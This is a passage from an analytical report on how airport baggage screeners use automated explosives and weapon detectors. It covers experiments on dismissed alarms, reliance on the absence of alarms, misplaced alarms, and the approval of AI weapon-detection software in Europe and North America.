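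### From the simulator to the checkpoint

About 8% of the images in the 2020 experiment contained explosives, compared with 1–2% at real checkpoints, where nearly all of the explosives are test images or dummy bombs. At the checkpoint rate, 4–8% of the state-of-the-art machine's alarms would be correct, compared with 11–20% for the low false alarm machine. For a computed tomography scanner with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, 14–25% of alarms would be correct.

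If compliance falls along with the positive predictive value, screeners at airports may dismiss even more correct alarms than they did in the experiment, and pressure from queues may add to this. On the other hand, screeners may be more careful at work, where wrongly dismissing an alarm could kill people. At San Francisco, operators of the early bomb detectors cancelled only about one correct alarm in eight, although most of the alarms they saw were also false. However, they had tomographic slices and density readings, and they knew about the test. The figure of one half therefore applies to bare explosives in these simulated images and is not an estimate of what screeners miss at a checkpoint.

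Hügli and colleagues recommend that screeners have clear instructions for responding to alarms if the positive predictive value is below 0.5. CASRA specifies that either every flagged bag should go to secondary search or the decision should be automated. In practice, the condition applies to almost every machine. If 1–2% of bags contain explosives, a machine with an 80% hit rate would need a false alarm rate of about 0.8–1.6% to reach 0.5, well below any rate CASRA gives for existing machines.

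CASRA's simulations suggest that a checkpoint could search every flagged bag without extra staff if the machine flags only about 5% of bags. The low false alarm machine would then send at least 60 of every 100 bare explosives to secondary search, and screeners might spot some of the others. With the state-of-the-art machine, screeners who were free to cancel its alarms could have caught at most 57. A machine that flags fewer explosives can therefore lead to more of them being caught if every alarm leads to a search.

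The drawback is more searches of harmless bags, about 50 per 1,000 compared with roughly 22 if screeners accept 11% of the state-of-the-art machine's false alarms. The lower hit rate also means 40 of the 100 bare explosives pass without an alarm, instead of 14. Hügli argues that a 60% chance of detection might still deter terrorists, who have often chosen methods with a low risk of being caught. The experiment did not test deterrence, and the argument is weaker if attackers can learn which explosives the machine tends to miss.

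## Bombs the machine did not flag: the laptop experiment

Professional screeners dismissed many correct alarms in the 2020 experiment by Hügli and colleagues. Two years later, the same team published an experiment that also measured how often screeners found a bomb when the machine raised no alarm. The team wanted to know whether passengers could leave laptops and other electronics in their bags. It concluded that screeners ignored too many alarms and also relied too much on the machine when it raised none, but the evidence for ignored alarms is much stronger.

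### Sixteen bombs in 384 images

Huegli and colleagues tested 100 certified screeners at one international airport and analysed results from 98, excluding two who had accidentally received the same ID number. About half had more than a year's experience. The researchers randomly divided the screeners into three groups. The unaided tray group saw electronics in separate trays and had no help from a machine. The aided tray group saw the same trays with the machine's alarms. The bag group also had the alarms but saw the electronics packed inside bags.

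Each screener judged 384 images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife, always inside an electronic device. Half of these devices were notebook computers and half were everyday objects such as speakerphones and water kettles. A bomb inside a device is hard to recognise because the device's own parts obscure those of the bomb. The other 336 images were harmless.

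X-ray experts simulated the machine by drawing red frames by hand on 12 of the 16 bombs and on 34 harmless images, but on none of the guns or knives. This gave the machine a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of about 10%. The published false alarm rate is 9%, apparently because it also counts the images with guns and knives. About one alarm in four was correct. Before the test, the screeners learned the machine's hit and false alarm rates and practised on 56 images with feedback. They got no feedback during the test.

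### Harder images, fewer "threat" answers

| | Aided tray group | Bag group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Unflagged bombs missed | 60% | 82% |
| False alarms accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Unflagged harmless images stopped | 9% | 3% |

Packing the electronics in bags lowered compliance and raised reliance. Huegli and colleagues attribute both changes to the difficulty of the images. On their account, screeners who can't make out what is inside a packed laptop can't confirm a correct alarm, and they tend to dismiss it because they have seen so many false ones. They also can't see when the machine has missed a bomb, so they accept the lack of an alarm.

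Screeners in both groups were about equally good at telling correct alarms from false ones, with a d′ of about 1.3, but the bag group accepted fewer alarms of both kinds. This suggests that the bag group dismissed alarms because they were more reluctant to answer "threat", not because they were less able to recognise bombs inside red frames. The estimates are rough, and the difference in accepted false alarms (13% against 8%) was not statistically significant.

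Whatever the cause, this reluctance did not extend to guns and knives. Screeners detected guns very well in all three groups and detected knives slightly better in the bag group than in the other two.

Huegli and colleagues call the dismissed alarms a cry-wolf effect, but a moderate one, because screeners still accepted correct alarms far more often than false ones. Both aided groups received the same 34 false alarms, so the experiment can't show that false alarms caused the dismissals. It did find that harder images led screeners to dismiss more correct alarms.

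### What the dismissed alarms cost

The share of all bombs that screener and machine caught together follows from the table:

combined hit rate = 0.75 × (share of correct alarms accepted) + 0.25 × (share of unflagged bombs found)

aided tray group: 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40 ≈ 54%

bag group: 0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.18 ≈ 39%

The machine alone flagged 75% of the bombs, so both groups did much worse than if they had obeyed it. In each group, about two thirds of the missed bombs were ones the machine had flagged and participants had dismissed. In the bag group, 61 of every 100 bombs would get through, about 40 of them after a correct alarm. This comparison doesn't require an unaided control group because it is with the machine working alone.

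If every alarm led to a secondary search, the combined hit rate would be the machine's 75% plus the percentage of all bombs that screeners found without an alarm. The table below shows the estimated results, assuming that the secondary search always finds the bomb and that screeners inspect unflagged images as carefully as before.

| | Trays, alarms resolved on screen | Trays, every alarm searched | Bags, alarms resolved on screen | Bags, every alarm searched |
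|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs caught | 54% | 85% | 39% | 80% |
| Searches per 1,000 harmless images | 94 | 182 | 35 | 128 |

Searching every alarm would therefore add about 90 needless searches per 1,000 images, whichever way the bags were packed. In the experiment, that is five or six needless searches for each extra bomb caught. If one bag in a million contained a bomb, the figure would be well over 200,000.

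Huegli and colleagues recommend letting passengers leave electronics in their bags and sending every flagged bag to secondary search. On these estimates, that would catch 80% of bombs, compared with 54% under the common practice of putting electronics in separate trays and resolving alarms on screen. It would require more searches per image but produce fewer images, because each passenger's electronics would no longer need their own tray.

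The drawbacks in practice depend heavily on how often the machine alarms on harmless electronics. All 34 false alarms in the experiment were on images with electronic devices, and only 48 of the 336 harmless images contained such a device. A machine that flagged devices this freely would alarm much more often at an airport where most bags contain electronics.

### Did screeners rely too much on silence?

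Huegli and colleagues write that screeners missed most of the unflagged bombs because they "over-relied" on the machine's judgement, and count every such miss as an omission error. That does not follow without knowing how many of the same bombs screeners miss when they work alone.

The unaided tray group saw the same bombs in the same trays, which makes it the right comparison for the aided tray group, but Huegli and colleagues do not report how many of the four unflagged bombs it found. They plot its detection rate for all 16 bombs without stating the number, and report that it was significantly lower than the aided tray group's 54%. With groups of this size, a significant difference would normally require a gap of at least about eight points, which puts the unaided group at about 46% or below.

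The aided tray group found 40% of the unflagged bombs. If those four bombs were as hard to detect as the rest, the lack of a flag reduced detection by at most about six percentage points, and perhaps not at all. Screeners would have missed most of the other 60% even without the machine.

The harmless images also give little sign that the aided tray group took the machine's silence as an all-clear. The aid nearly doubled the rate at which screeners stopped harmless images, so the unaided tray group must have stopped about 5% of them. The aided tray group stopped about 9% of the harmless images that the machine had not flagged. If they had taken silence as an all-clear, they should have stopped fewer of these images than the unaided group did. People in the blurred-digit experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues likewise showed no reliance on a green cue when a quarter of the red cues were wrong,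 and in the laptop experiment three quarters of the alarms were wrong.

The aid also did not make screeners any quicker to judge images when electronics were in trays. They would probably have finished sooner if they had been leaving the search for bombs to the machine, so this is evidence, though only indirect, that they were still searching themselves.

### Packed bags without a comparison

The bag group's 82% is more alarming but harder to interpret, because nobody searched the packed bags without the machine. Leaving electronics in bags makes bombs harder to find even without a machine to rely on. In *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel (2013) tested 80 certified screeners who had no automated aid. Half saw laptops and bags separately, and half saw the laptops inside the bags. Within each half, some had a single view and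 others had five, which they could play as a short rotating sequence.

Screeners were much worse at detecting bombs when the laptops stayed in the bags. Even with the rotating views, they did about 2.4 standard deviations worse than screeners who saw laptops separately in a single view. Bombs built into a laptop inside a bag were the hardest to find. Mendes and colleagues withheld the scores for security reasons and used a different X-ray machine, so one can't subtract their result from the 82%. But it shows that difficulty alone could plausibly account for the whole increase in misses from 60% in trays to 82% in bags.

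One result does fit the idea that screeners relied on the machine to find bombs. The bag group still found guns and knives, which the machine did not help with, and did badly only on bombs, which it was meant to detect. But in the experiment by Mendes and colleagues, which had no such machine, packing also hurt the detection of bombs far more than that of guns.

Another weakness is that each screener saw only four unflagged bombs, two in notebooks and two in everyday objects. The published margins of error (about six percentage points either way) account for differences between screeners but not between bombs. If one of the four bombs was almost invisible, it could have added up to 25 points to the miss rate.

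Some evidence suggests that this happened. Averaged over both aided groups, screeners missed 83% of the unflagged bombs in notebooks and 60% of those in everyday objects, a gap as large as the one between bags and trays. But across all 16 bombs, the type of device made no difference to detection. The two unflagged notebook bombs may therefore have been unusually hard to detect. Huegli and colleagues do not explain how the experts chose which bombs to leave unflagged.

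### Was trusting silence reasonable?

Even if an unaided group had found more of the unflagged bombs in packed bags, this would not settle whether the screeners gave too much weight to the absence of a flag, because even an ideal user of the machine would miss more of these bombs than they would unaided. Suppose a screener working alone finds 40% of the bombs and stops 5% of harmless images. If this screener believed the machine's published rates and made the best use of them, they would find only about 12% of the unflagged bombs, whereas the bag group found 18%.

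Huegli and colleagues describe screeners' reliance on the absence of an alarm as seemingly rational, since 334 of the 338 unflagged images contained no bomb. They also argue that the results are evidence against complacency, because screeners dismissed around 90% of false alarms and passed unflagged images without bombs more often than those with bombs. Screeners who had stopped looking would have passed both kinds equally often. These arguments are difficult to reconcile with the researchers' claim that screeners over-relied on the machine.

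Their defence of the screeners has a gap, however, because the figure of 334 out of 338 includes hundreds of images without electronics, and a screener can usually see whether an image contains a laptop. Among images with a device, the machine flagged 75% of the bombs and 71% of the harmless devices (34 of 48), so the lack of an alarm was almost no evidence of whether a given device held a bomb. The ideal user in the example would then still find about 36% of the unflagged bombs. By that standard, the bag group's 18% could be too low if screeners working alone would have found about 40% in packed bags, which nobody knows.

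Blaming the screeners for this would be harsh, because they knew the machine's overall rates but could learn only from the practice images that its false alarms were concentrated on electronics. An airport that tells its staff only a machine's average accuracy may cause the same problem if the machine does much worse on some kinds of bag.

### Stated trust and behaviour

After the test, the screeners who had the aid filled in a 12-item questionnaire about how much they trusted it, with statements such as "The system is reliable." Among the 59 who completed the questionnaire, trust did not significantly predict behaviour. Its correlation was −0.22 with accepting correct alarms and 0.20 with passing unflagged bombs, and the other four correlations were closer to zero.

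Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who found the images too hard resorted to a rule of thumb such as probability matching, which need not reflect what they thought of the machine. Huegli and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Chavaillaz and colleagues that trust and behaviour were only vaguely related.

A weak link remains possible, because with 59 people a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant. The questionnaire also covers the machine as a whole, so a screener who distrusts its alarms but trusts it when it raises none might give it the same middling score as one who has no strong view of either. Whether someone accepts a correct alarm also depends partly on whether they can see the bomb, which has nothing to do with trust. In any case, a manager could not use these ratings to identify the screeners most likely to dismiss correct alarms or miss unflagged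 bombs.

### The control group that would settle it

The experiment lacked a group that searched the same packed bags without the machine. If such a group missed 60% of the four unflagged bombs, for example, the machine's failure to flag them would have raised the bag group's miss rate by 22 percentage points. With about 30 screeners in each group, an effect that large would be easy to detect, but one below about ten points might not be.

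Researchers studying breast cancer screening have made this kind of comparison. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 film readers examine 60 sets of mammograms with computer prompts. Half the sets showed a cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers for which the computer's output was wrong. Another 19 readers examined the same cases without prompts. The readers with prompts found fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the computer had failed to mark correctly. Some of the gap could reflect differences between the readers, since the two groups took part in separate studies, but the result is much closer to evidence of automation bias than anything in the laptop experiment.

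A better baggage experiment would also vary which bombs the machine misses, so that each bomb has a red frame for some screeners and not for others. An unusually difficult bomb would then affect the flagged and unflagged results equally. The experiment would need more than four unflagged bombs per person, which would require either a longer session or a machine that misses bombs more often. More frequent misses might change how much screeners rely on the machine.

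Researchers have to do this work in a simulator, where they know what is in every bag. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains the equivalent problem in hospitals, where a trial with real patients can't count all the cancers that readers miss, because the readers don't know they have missed them.

Huegli and colleagues could make the comparison for trays without a new experiment, because the unaided tray group has already judged the four bombs that the machine did not flag for the aided group.

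## Alarms that point to the wrong place

In the laptop experiment, every frame on a bag with a bomb marked the bomb. Real detectors also produce miscues, which are alarms that mark a harmless object when the threat is elsewhere in the bag. For example, an explosives detector may frame a block of cheese in a bag that also holds a knife. The screener looks inside the frame, recognises the cheese and may pass the bag without seeing the knife.

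In *Effects of automation failure in a luggage screening task* (2005), Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan had students look for knives in greyscale X-ray images with an aid that marked the suspected spot. According to Huegli and colleagues, correct marks helped the students, especially when the aid was usually right. When the mark was on something else, the students missed most of the knives.

### Marking an item or the whole bag

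A direct cue marks a particular item, while an indirect cue warns about the whole bag. In *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, Goh (2005) compared the two by drawing either a green circle around the suspect item or a green border around the entire image.

An indirect cue marks the whole bag, so it cannot point to the wrong place within it. If cheese triggers a border around a bag that also holds a knife, the warning is correct by luck, and the screener still has to search the whole image.

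Direct cues still work better overall. In *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018) gave 120 people direct cues, indirect cues or a choice between them, while another 20 worked without an aid. Direct cues clearly improved detection and speed, and letting people choose did not help. In Goh's experiment, students made better use of direct cues than indirect ones, and a more reliable aid improved their performance much more when it marked the item.

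After Goh took the aid away, her students also did better than students who had never had one, particularly if they had used the more reliable direct cue. They had spent longer looking at the targets, which may have taught them what to look for.

Wrong advice does harm even without a mark on the image. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) showed volunteers mammograms with a message beside the image saying that a cancer was present or likely. Volunteers made more errors when the advice was wrong, even though nothing on the image drew their eyes to a particular spot.

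### How a frame shortens the search

A red frame stands out, so people tend to look there first. If the framed object is harmless, they have to decide how much of the rest of the image to search. People are poor at remembering where they have already looked, so they often stop before checking everything.

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) measured how a misplaced mark affects the decision to stop searching. They analysed results from 163 people who looked for a letter T among Ls, against a cloudy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no marks, while the other two saw a red circle on every display with a T and on half of those without. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time for one of these groups and 25% of the time for the other.

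People whose circle was usually correct found 78% of the Ts, compared with 63% for people with no circles. But when the circle was around an L, they found only 42%. They also gave up sooner on displays that had a circle but no T, answering after 3.3 seconds instead of 4.4. People whose circle was usually wrong found 62% of the Ts it didn't mark and searched for as long as people with no circles.

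Stopping early was partly reasonable in this task. In the group with the usually correct circle, only 20% of the displays with a circled L had a T elsewhere, compared with 33% of all displays. In the other group the figure was 43%, so a circled L was a reason to keep looking. Participants estimated 23% and 37%, close to the true figures. (Moher and colleagues give 12.5% and 37.5%, but these are shares of all displays with a circle.)

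A mark can also shorten a search when it carries no information. Moher found that people missed more targets and gave up sooner when a display contained a conspicuous object that was never the target. Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, later tracked people's eyes in a similar task. When the display contained such an object, people searched less of it, even though they avoided looking at the object. They more often failed to look at the target, and more often looked straight at it without recognising it.

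Moher originally explained this effect by proposing that people settle for a less complete search. Becker, Moher and colleagues (2025), in *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search*, argue instead that a conspicuous object quickly adds to the evidence on which people base their answer. They found that the effect reversed when the object shared features with the target. If they are right, a screener who sees at once that a framed object is harmless may feel surer that the whole bag is harmless.

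Experiments modelled on medical screening show the same narrowing of search. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* describes work by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) with 47 lay observers, half of whom had an aid that marked 75% of targets and 10% of other objects. Moher and colleagues report that these observers looked at less of the image when it was marked, and missed more targets when a mark was on something other than a target. Alberdi and colleagues found a similar pattern among mammogram readers.

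The effect of a misplaced alarm also depends on what it marks. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues had 120 students look for guns and knives with an aid that sometimes framed a harmless object. Half the students saw frames around harmless objects that resembled weapons, such as a suitcase part shaped like a gun, while the rest saw frames around objects that did not. Sensitivity (d′) was lower in the group that saw lookalikes, at 2.14 compared with 2.57. That group's average sensitivity and criterion imply that it stopped about 19% of harmless bags, compared with 7% for the other group. Explaining to students why the aid might make such mistakes did not improve detection.

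### Frames on bags with guns and knives

Those wrong frames were all on harmless bags, and Chavaillaz and colleagues called for research on miscues. Three of them then helped to run such an experiment, in which Huegli and colleagues tested 112 professional screeners at one international airport. They analysed results from 99, after excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who had not completed every trial.

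Each screener judged 534 colour images of cabin bags, with two views of each bag and up to 15 seconds to decide. The bags contained 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives, with at most one of these per bag. A simulated explosives detector framed 48 of the bombs, a hit rate of 75%. It also gave 32 false alarms, or 7% of the 470 images without a bomb. The three groups differed only in where those false alarms fell.

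| Group | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | Wrong alarms on bags with a gun | Wrong alarms on bags with a knife | Bombs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% |
| Mixed | 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% |

The group with only false alarms is a good comparison for the other two because it searched for the same guns and knives, but no bag containing one had a frame on it. It found significantly more knives than either group with miscues, a difference of about 8 percentage points.

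Guns are larger than knives and vary less in shape, and miscues affected their detection less. Only the mixed group found significantly fewer guns than the group with false alarms. The bomb detection rate did not differ significantly between groups and was well above the machine's 75%, so screeners must also have found most of the bombs that the machine missed.

Huegli and colleagues call the drop in knife detection a spill-over effect, because a machine that detects one kind of threat made people worse at finding another. Using the machine sensibly might explain missed bombs but not missed knives, because an explosives detector's alarm, or lack of one, is normally no evidence about knives.

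In this experiment, wrong alarms were even a reason to search harder, because images with a wrong alarm were more likely to contain a gun or knife. About 12% of all images contained one, compared with 50% of images with a wrong alarm in the mixed group and 100% in the group with only miscues.

The 8-point difference also understates the harm to an individual search, because it is an average over all 32 knives, at most half of which were in bags with a miscue. If a frame affects only the image it appears on, each miscue in the miscue-only group reduced the chance of finding the knife by about 16 points.

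That is still less than in the 2005 student experiment, where participants missed most of the knives in images with a miscue. Huegli and colleagues suggest that colour made the weapons easier to spot. The students' inexperience may also have contributed. Their aid may have contributed too, because it was meant to detect knives, so a mark in one place gave them some reason to think the knife was not elsewhere.

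The scoring may exaggerate the practical harm, because a knife counted as found only if the screener clicked on it. A screener who mistook the framed object for a bomb and clicked on that instead was scored as missing the knife. At an airport, that screener would have sent the bag to secondary search, where a colleague might have found the knife. Screeners recognised most miscues, so such mistakes probably explain only part of the difference.

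### Why mixed errors did as much harm

Huegli and colleagues write that screeners performed worse with mixed errors than with miscues alone. The evidence for this is weak, because the two groups did not differ detectably on knives and the difference on guns was not statistically significant. But even equal harm is surprising, because the mixed group had half as many miscues. If knife detection fell by 8 points in both groups and frames affected only the images they appeared on, each miscue lowered detection on its image by about 32 points in the mixed group and 16 in the miscue-only group.

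Their explanation is that consistent errors are easier to adapt to. In the group with only miscues, a wrong alarm always meant the bag contained a gun or knife, so screeners may have learned to keep looking. In the mixed group, half the wrong alarms were on harmless bags, so screeners could not assume this. The letter experiment by Moher and colleagues makes this explanation plausible, since people kept searching when a misplaced circle often meant the target was elsewhere.

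However, if the screeners had fully learned the pattern, they should have found more knives than the group with only false alarms. They found fewer, so adaptation at best reduced the harm. The screeners had little opportunity to learn the pattern, because Huegli and colleagues told them that miscues could occur but not how often, and gave feedback only on the 66 practice images, eight of which contained a gun or knife.

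Another possible explanation is that the mixed group may have been slightly less skilled by chance, since each group had only about 33 screeners. The mixed group also found the fewest bombs, although the machine treated bombs identically in all three groups. But the differences in bomb detection were too small to establish this, and the experiment did not measure how well each group searched without the machine.

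### Why complacency is a poor explanation

Huegli and colleagues reject the explanation that screeners checked only the frame because they trusted the machine to do the searching. Screeners accepted correct alarms much more often than wrong ones, and they accepted fewer wrong alarms when all the wrong alarms were miscues. The researchers take this as a sign that screeners actively adapted. They also argue that nobody could become complacent about a machine when only 48 of its 80 alarms are correct.

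The first result shows that screeners examined the object inside the frame, but not that they searched the rest of the bag, where the knife was. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a similar pattern among radiologists, who looked only briefly at false AI marks on mammograms but still judged them well. People who correctly dismiss a wrong mark may still not search thoroughly afterwards.

The second result may be partly a product of the scoring. Screeners accepted an alarm by clicking on the framed object. On a bag with a miscue, a screener who spotted the gun would click on the gun instead, which counted as rejecting the alarm. A harmless bag has no gun to click on. Screeners would therefore have accepted fewer miscues than ordinary false alarms even if they had not adapted.

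Still, there is little sign of excessive trust. Screeners in all three groups rated their trust in the machine at about 3 out of 7, and their response times did not differ between groups. An effect on attention would explain the missed knives even if no one trusted the machine to find them. The experiment can't confirm this, because the published response times don't separate images with a wrong frame from those without one. Huegli and colleagues recommend eye tracking to find out whether screeners stop searching or look at the knife without recognising it.

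### Whether rarer threats would make it worse

Almost a quarter of the images in the experiment contained a threat, a far higher share than at a real checkpoint. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm at checkpoints, because people search less thoroughly when targets are rare. They cite *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017), but its results are less clear than the citation suggests.

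Kunar and colleagues trained volunteers to find cancers in mammograms. In one pair of experiments the volunteers looked for a single known cancer, and in another they looked for various masses, some of them benign. A red box marked most cancers correctly but was sometimes in the wrong place or absent. The table shows the share of cancers that people missed. The last column has results from separate experiments in which people worked unaided.

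| Task | Box in the wrong place | No box on this image | Unaided experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer, common | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| One known cancer, rare | 14.8% | 25.8% | 10.2% |
| Various masses, common | 24.8% | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Various masses, rare | 24.4% | 16.3% | 20.0% |

When the known cancer became rare, the miss rate with a misplaced box rose from 2.5% to 14.8%, but people without an aid also missed more. Compared with no aid, a misplaced box added about 2 percentage points to the miss rate when the cancer was common and 5 when it was rare. For various masses, it added about 16 points when they were common and 4 when they were rare. These comparisons are rough because they involve different people, and they do not show that rarity consistently makes a misplaced box more harmful.

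When the known cancer was rare, people did better with a misplaced box than with no box. About 6% of images with a box contained a cancer, compared with 0.5% of images without a box, so any box was a reason to look carefully. An explosives alarm gives a screener no comparable reason to look for a knife. Moher and colleagues note that Russell and Kunar found similar effects of marks in letter searches, whether targets were common or very rare.

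Screeners at an airport will probably miss more knives than they did in the experiment, with or without a frame, but it is unclear whether each miscue would cause more misses than it did there. Miscues would affect a smaller share of knives. In the experiment, half the knives in the group with only miscues were in bags with a wrong frame. If explosives alarms are unrelated to knives, a detector with a 7% false alarm rate would put a wrong frame on about 7% of bags with a knife.

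If a miscue lowers the chance of detecting a knife by 16 to 32 points, such a detector would reduce knife detection by about one or two points overall, instead of 8. With a 20% false alarm rate, the loss would be about three to six points. These estimates assume that miscues reduce detection as much at work as in the experiment, and that wrong frames don't make people search other bags less thoroughly.

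An attacker could make miscues much more common by packing something that reliably sets off the detector. The National Research Council had already worried about this trick with early bomb detectors. If screeners resolve alarms on screen, the frame around that item might draw their attention away from a knife in the same bag.

Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to secondary search. Under this policy, an attacker's decoy that triggered an alarm would get the bag opened. The screener who opened it would still have to search the whole bag, because testing only the object framed by the alarm for traces of explosive would clear a decoy such as cheese and could miss a knife elsewhere in the bag.

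## AI that recognises guns and knives

Automated prohibited item detection (APIDS) software is meant to find guns and knives. An explosives detector cannot find a knife, and its misplaced alarms can distract a screener from one. By late 2026, three companies had announced that APIDS software met a European standard, and one of them had installed it at US checkpoints.

### Learning a shape from examples

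APIDS uses deep learning to recognise weapons by shape rather than material, according to CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023). In deep learning, a neural network, which is a program with many layers of adjustable numbers called weights, learns the shapes from examples.

To train the network, developers collect X-ray images of bags, and people outline and label every gun and knife in them. The network takes in an image and gives regions of it scores for "pistol", "knife" and so on. At first these scores are close to random. The training program compares them with the labels, adjusts each of the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. The early layers come to respond to simple features such as edges, and the later ones to combinations of features, such as a barrel joined to a grip.

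The network learns to recognise knives from example images rather than from a definition, so its performance depends on those examples. Physics makes an explosives detector's false alarms fairly predictable, but APIDS errors tend to cluster on whatever the training images lacked. That could be an unusual object (a blade hidden in a belt buckle), angle (a knife seen edge-on) or background (a knife lying across a tangle of cables). False alarms also cluster on harmless objects that resemble weapons and seldom appeared in training.

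A high overall hit rate can hide a cluster of misses. Suppose testers pack 950 weapons of familiar types and 50 of unusual types. If the software finds 95% of the familiar ones and 20% of the unusual ones, its overall hit rate is still 91%. An attacker who packs one of the unusual types has an 80% chance of getting it past the software.

CASRA's report notes that AI does not tire or lose concentration, so its performance stays constant. Its errors are also constant, because the software gives the same image the same score each time, whereas a screener who misses a knife one day may spot it the next. An attacker who discovers a gap can therefore rely on it until the developer changes the software.

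How much a screener adds depends on whether the screener and the software miss the same weapons. On its research pages, CASRA lists three features that make weapons hard for people to recognise: an unusual viewpoint, other objects on top, and a complicated bag. All three can also make weapons harder for software to detect. Suppose the software misses 10 knives in 100 and a screener working alone misses 20. If their errors are independent, only 2 knives get past both. If the screener also misses all 10 that the software misses, those 10 get through and the screener adds nothing to the search for knives. People may have a greater advantage with unfamiliar weapons, because they can work out what a sharpened strip of metal is for without having seen one before.

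### Approvals in Europe

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states, runs a joint laboratory programme and publishes lists of equipment that meets a common standard. ECAC's list of 7 January 2026 had only one APIDS product, from the software company SeeTrue (ECAC, 2026). The 28 July list also included one from Smiths Detection. In November the US company BigBear.ai announced in a press release, *BigBear.ai's Pangiam Threat Detection Receives Europe-Wide ECAC Certification for Airport Security Screening* (2026), that its Pangiam Threat Detection software had met the standard.

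ECAC doesn't certify equipment, although all three companies describe their result as an ECAC certification. ECAC (2025) says it tests equipment only under laboratory conditions and sends the results to national authorities, which decide whether airports may use the equipment. However, according to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, the European Commission automatically treats equipment that passes as eligible for EU approval.

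Investor coverage blurs this distinction. *BigBear.ai Joins Exclusive Two-Member Club On Europe's Airport AI Screening Approved List* (Scott, 2026) presents the November result as a wider version of an approval the company received from the Netherlands in July. The July decision was an approval, but only for one country. It came from the Dutch National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security, according to the company's statement, *BigBear.ai's Pangiam Threat Detection Receives Dutch National Approval for Airport Security Screening*. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, had first tested the software against the European standard and some additional Dutch requirements. The November result is evidence that other countries can use in their own decisions.

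The national approvals in the table come from the companies' statements, including those of SeeTrue (2026) and Smiths Detection (2026).

| Software | Scanner | National approvals in Europe | Met the ECAC standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeTrue | Analogic ConneCT, Rapiscan 920CT | Netherlands (April 2025) | January 2026 |
| Smiths Detection | HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX | Netherlands and Germany (by April 2026) | April 2026 |
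| BigBear.ai | SureScan DETECT 1000 | Netherlands (July 2026) | November 2026 |

All these scanners use computed tomography, which gives the software a three-dimensional image to search and so should make awkward angles less of a problem. ECAC's list specifies the software version, the scanner and the trays, and a result is valid only for that configuration. The list gives no hit rates or false alarm rates. Like the FAA's certification of the first bomb detectors, the programme evaluates the technical performance of equipment, so a pass does not show how many weapons a screener and the software will catch together.

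### The United States and Canada

In October 2023, Gould and Wilson (2023) told Congress in *Role of Technology in Aviation Security* that TSA and scanner manufacturers were still developing software to detect guns and knives. In July 2026, SeeTrue (2026) announced that TSA had certified its detection software for use with the Analogic ConneCT scanner. The company had first installed the software at Indianapolis International Airport, in lanes for passengers TSA has vetted in advance. It then expanded to similar lanes at airports serving World Cup host cities.

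These installations are recent, and SeeTrue's statement includes no results from them. Expansion will also depend on how quickly TSA replaces its older scanners. At the time of the 2023 hearing, TSA had 781 of the 2,263 computed tomography scanners it wanted for checkpoints, and with its funding at that time, it expected to finish installing the rest in about 2042.

Canada is at an earlier stage. *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026), an update from the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority (CATSA), describes two efforts. One began in December 2025 at Toronto Pearson airport, where CATSA is collecting data on detection and false alarms from software attached to a multi-view X-ray machine. The other is a laboratory test with a computed tomography scanner in which officers see only the images that trigger an alarm, a use that Smiths Detection also advertises. At the time of the update, CATSA had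 just begun formal talks with the transport ministry on what the software must detect and how to approve it.

### Which error to expect

A pistol inside a red frame is usually recognisable, unlike a bare explosive, so screeners should dismiss fewer correct alarms from APIDS than from an explosives detector. They will probably still dismiss some, as they did with the weapon-marking aid tested by Chavaillaz and colleagues.

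Guns are also far more common than bombs. Gould and Wilson reported that TSA stopped a record 6,542 firearms at checkpoints in 2022, and their passenger figures imply about 736 million passengers in the 2022 fiscal year. That is roughly one gun for every 113,000 passengers, not counting any that officers missed. If each passenger has one bag, and the software flags 90% of guns and wrongly reports a gun in 1% of other bags, about one gun alarm in 1,250 would be correct. This is still low, but it is 50 times better than the one in 62,500 calculated earlier for a typical explosives detector and a one-in-a-million bomb. A screener who inspected 1,000 bags a day would also meet a real gun about once in 113 working days, and so would occasionally see a correct alarm.

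Trouble is more likely when the system raises no alarm. At the same assumed rates, only about one unflagged bag in 1.1 million would contain a gun. The screener would encounter such a bag about once in 1,100 working days, so they would learn from experience that searching unflagged bags for guns is a waste of time.

APIDS also removes one reason for screeners to search bags themselves. In the laptop experiment, screeners kept finding guns and knives, probably in part because they knew that the machine could detect only bombs and that finding weapons was up to them. When one program looks for explosives and another for weapons, screeners are solely responsible only for items that neither program covers. Gould and Wilson told Congress that better algorithms would let officers "focus on potential threats that are automatically identified". An officer who focused only on those threats would miss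 every weapon that the software missed.

This argument predicts that screeners will make omission errors, but it does not show that they do. Screeners might keep searching unflagged bags carefully, because the job requires it or because they distrust the software after seeing it mark umbrellas as guns.

### CASRA's eye-tracking experiment

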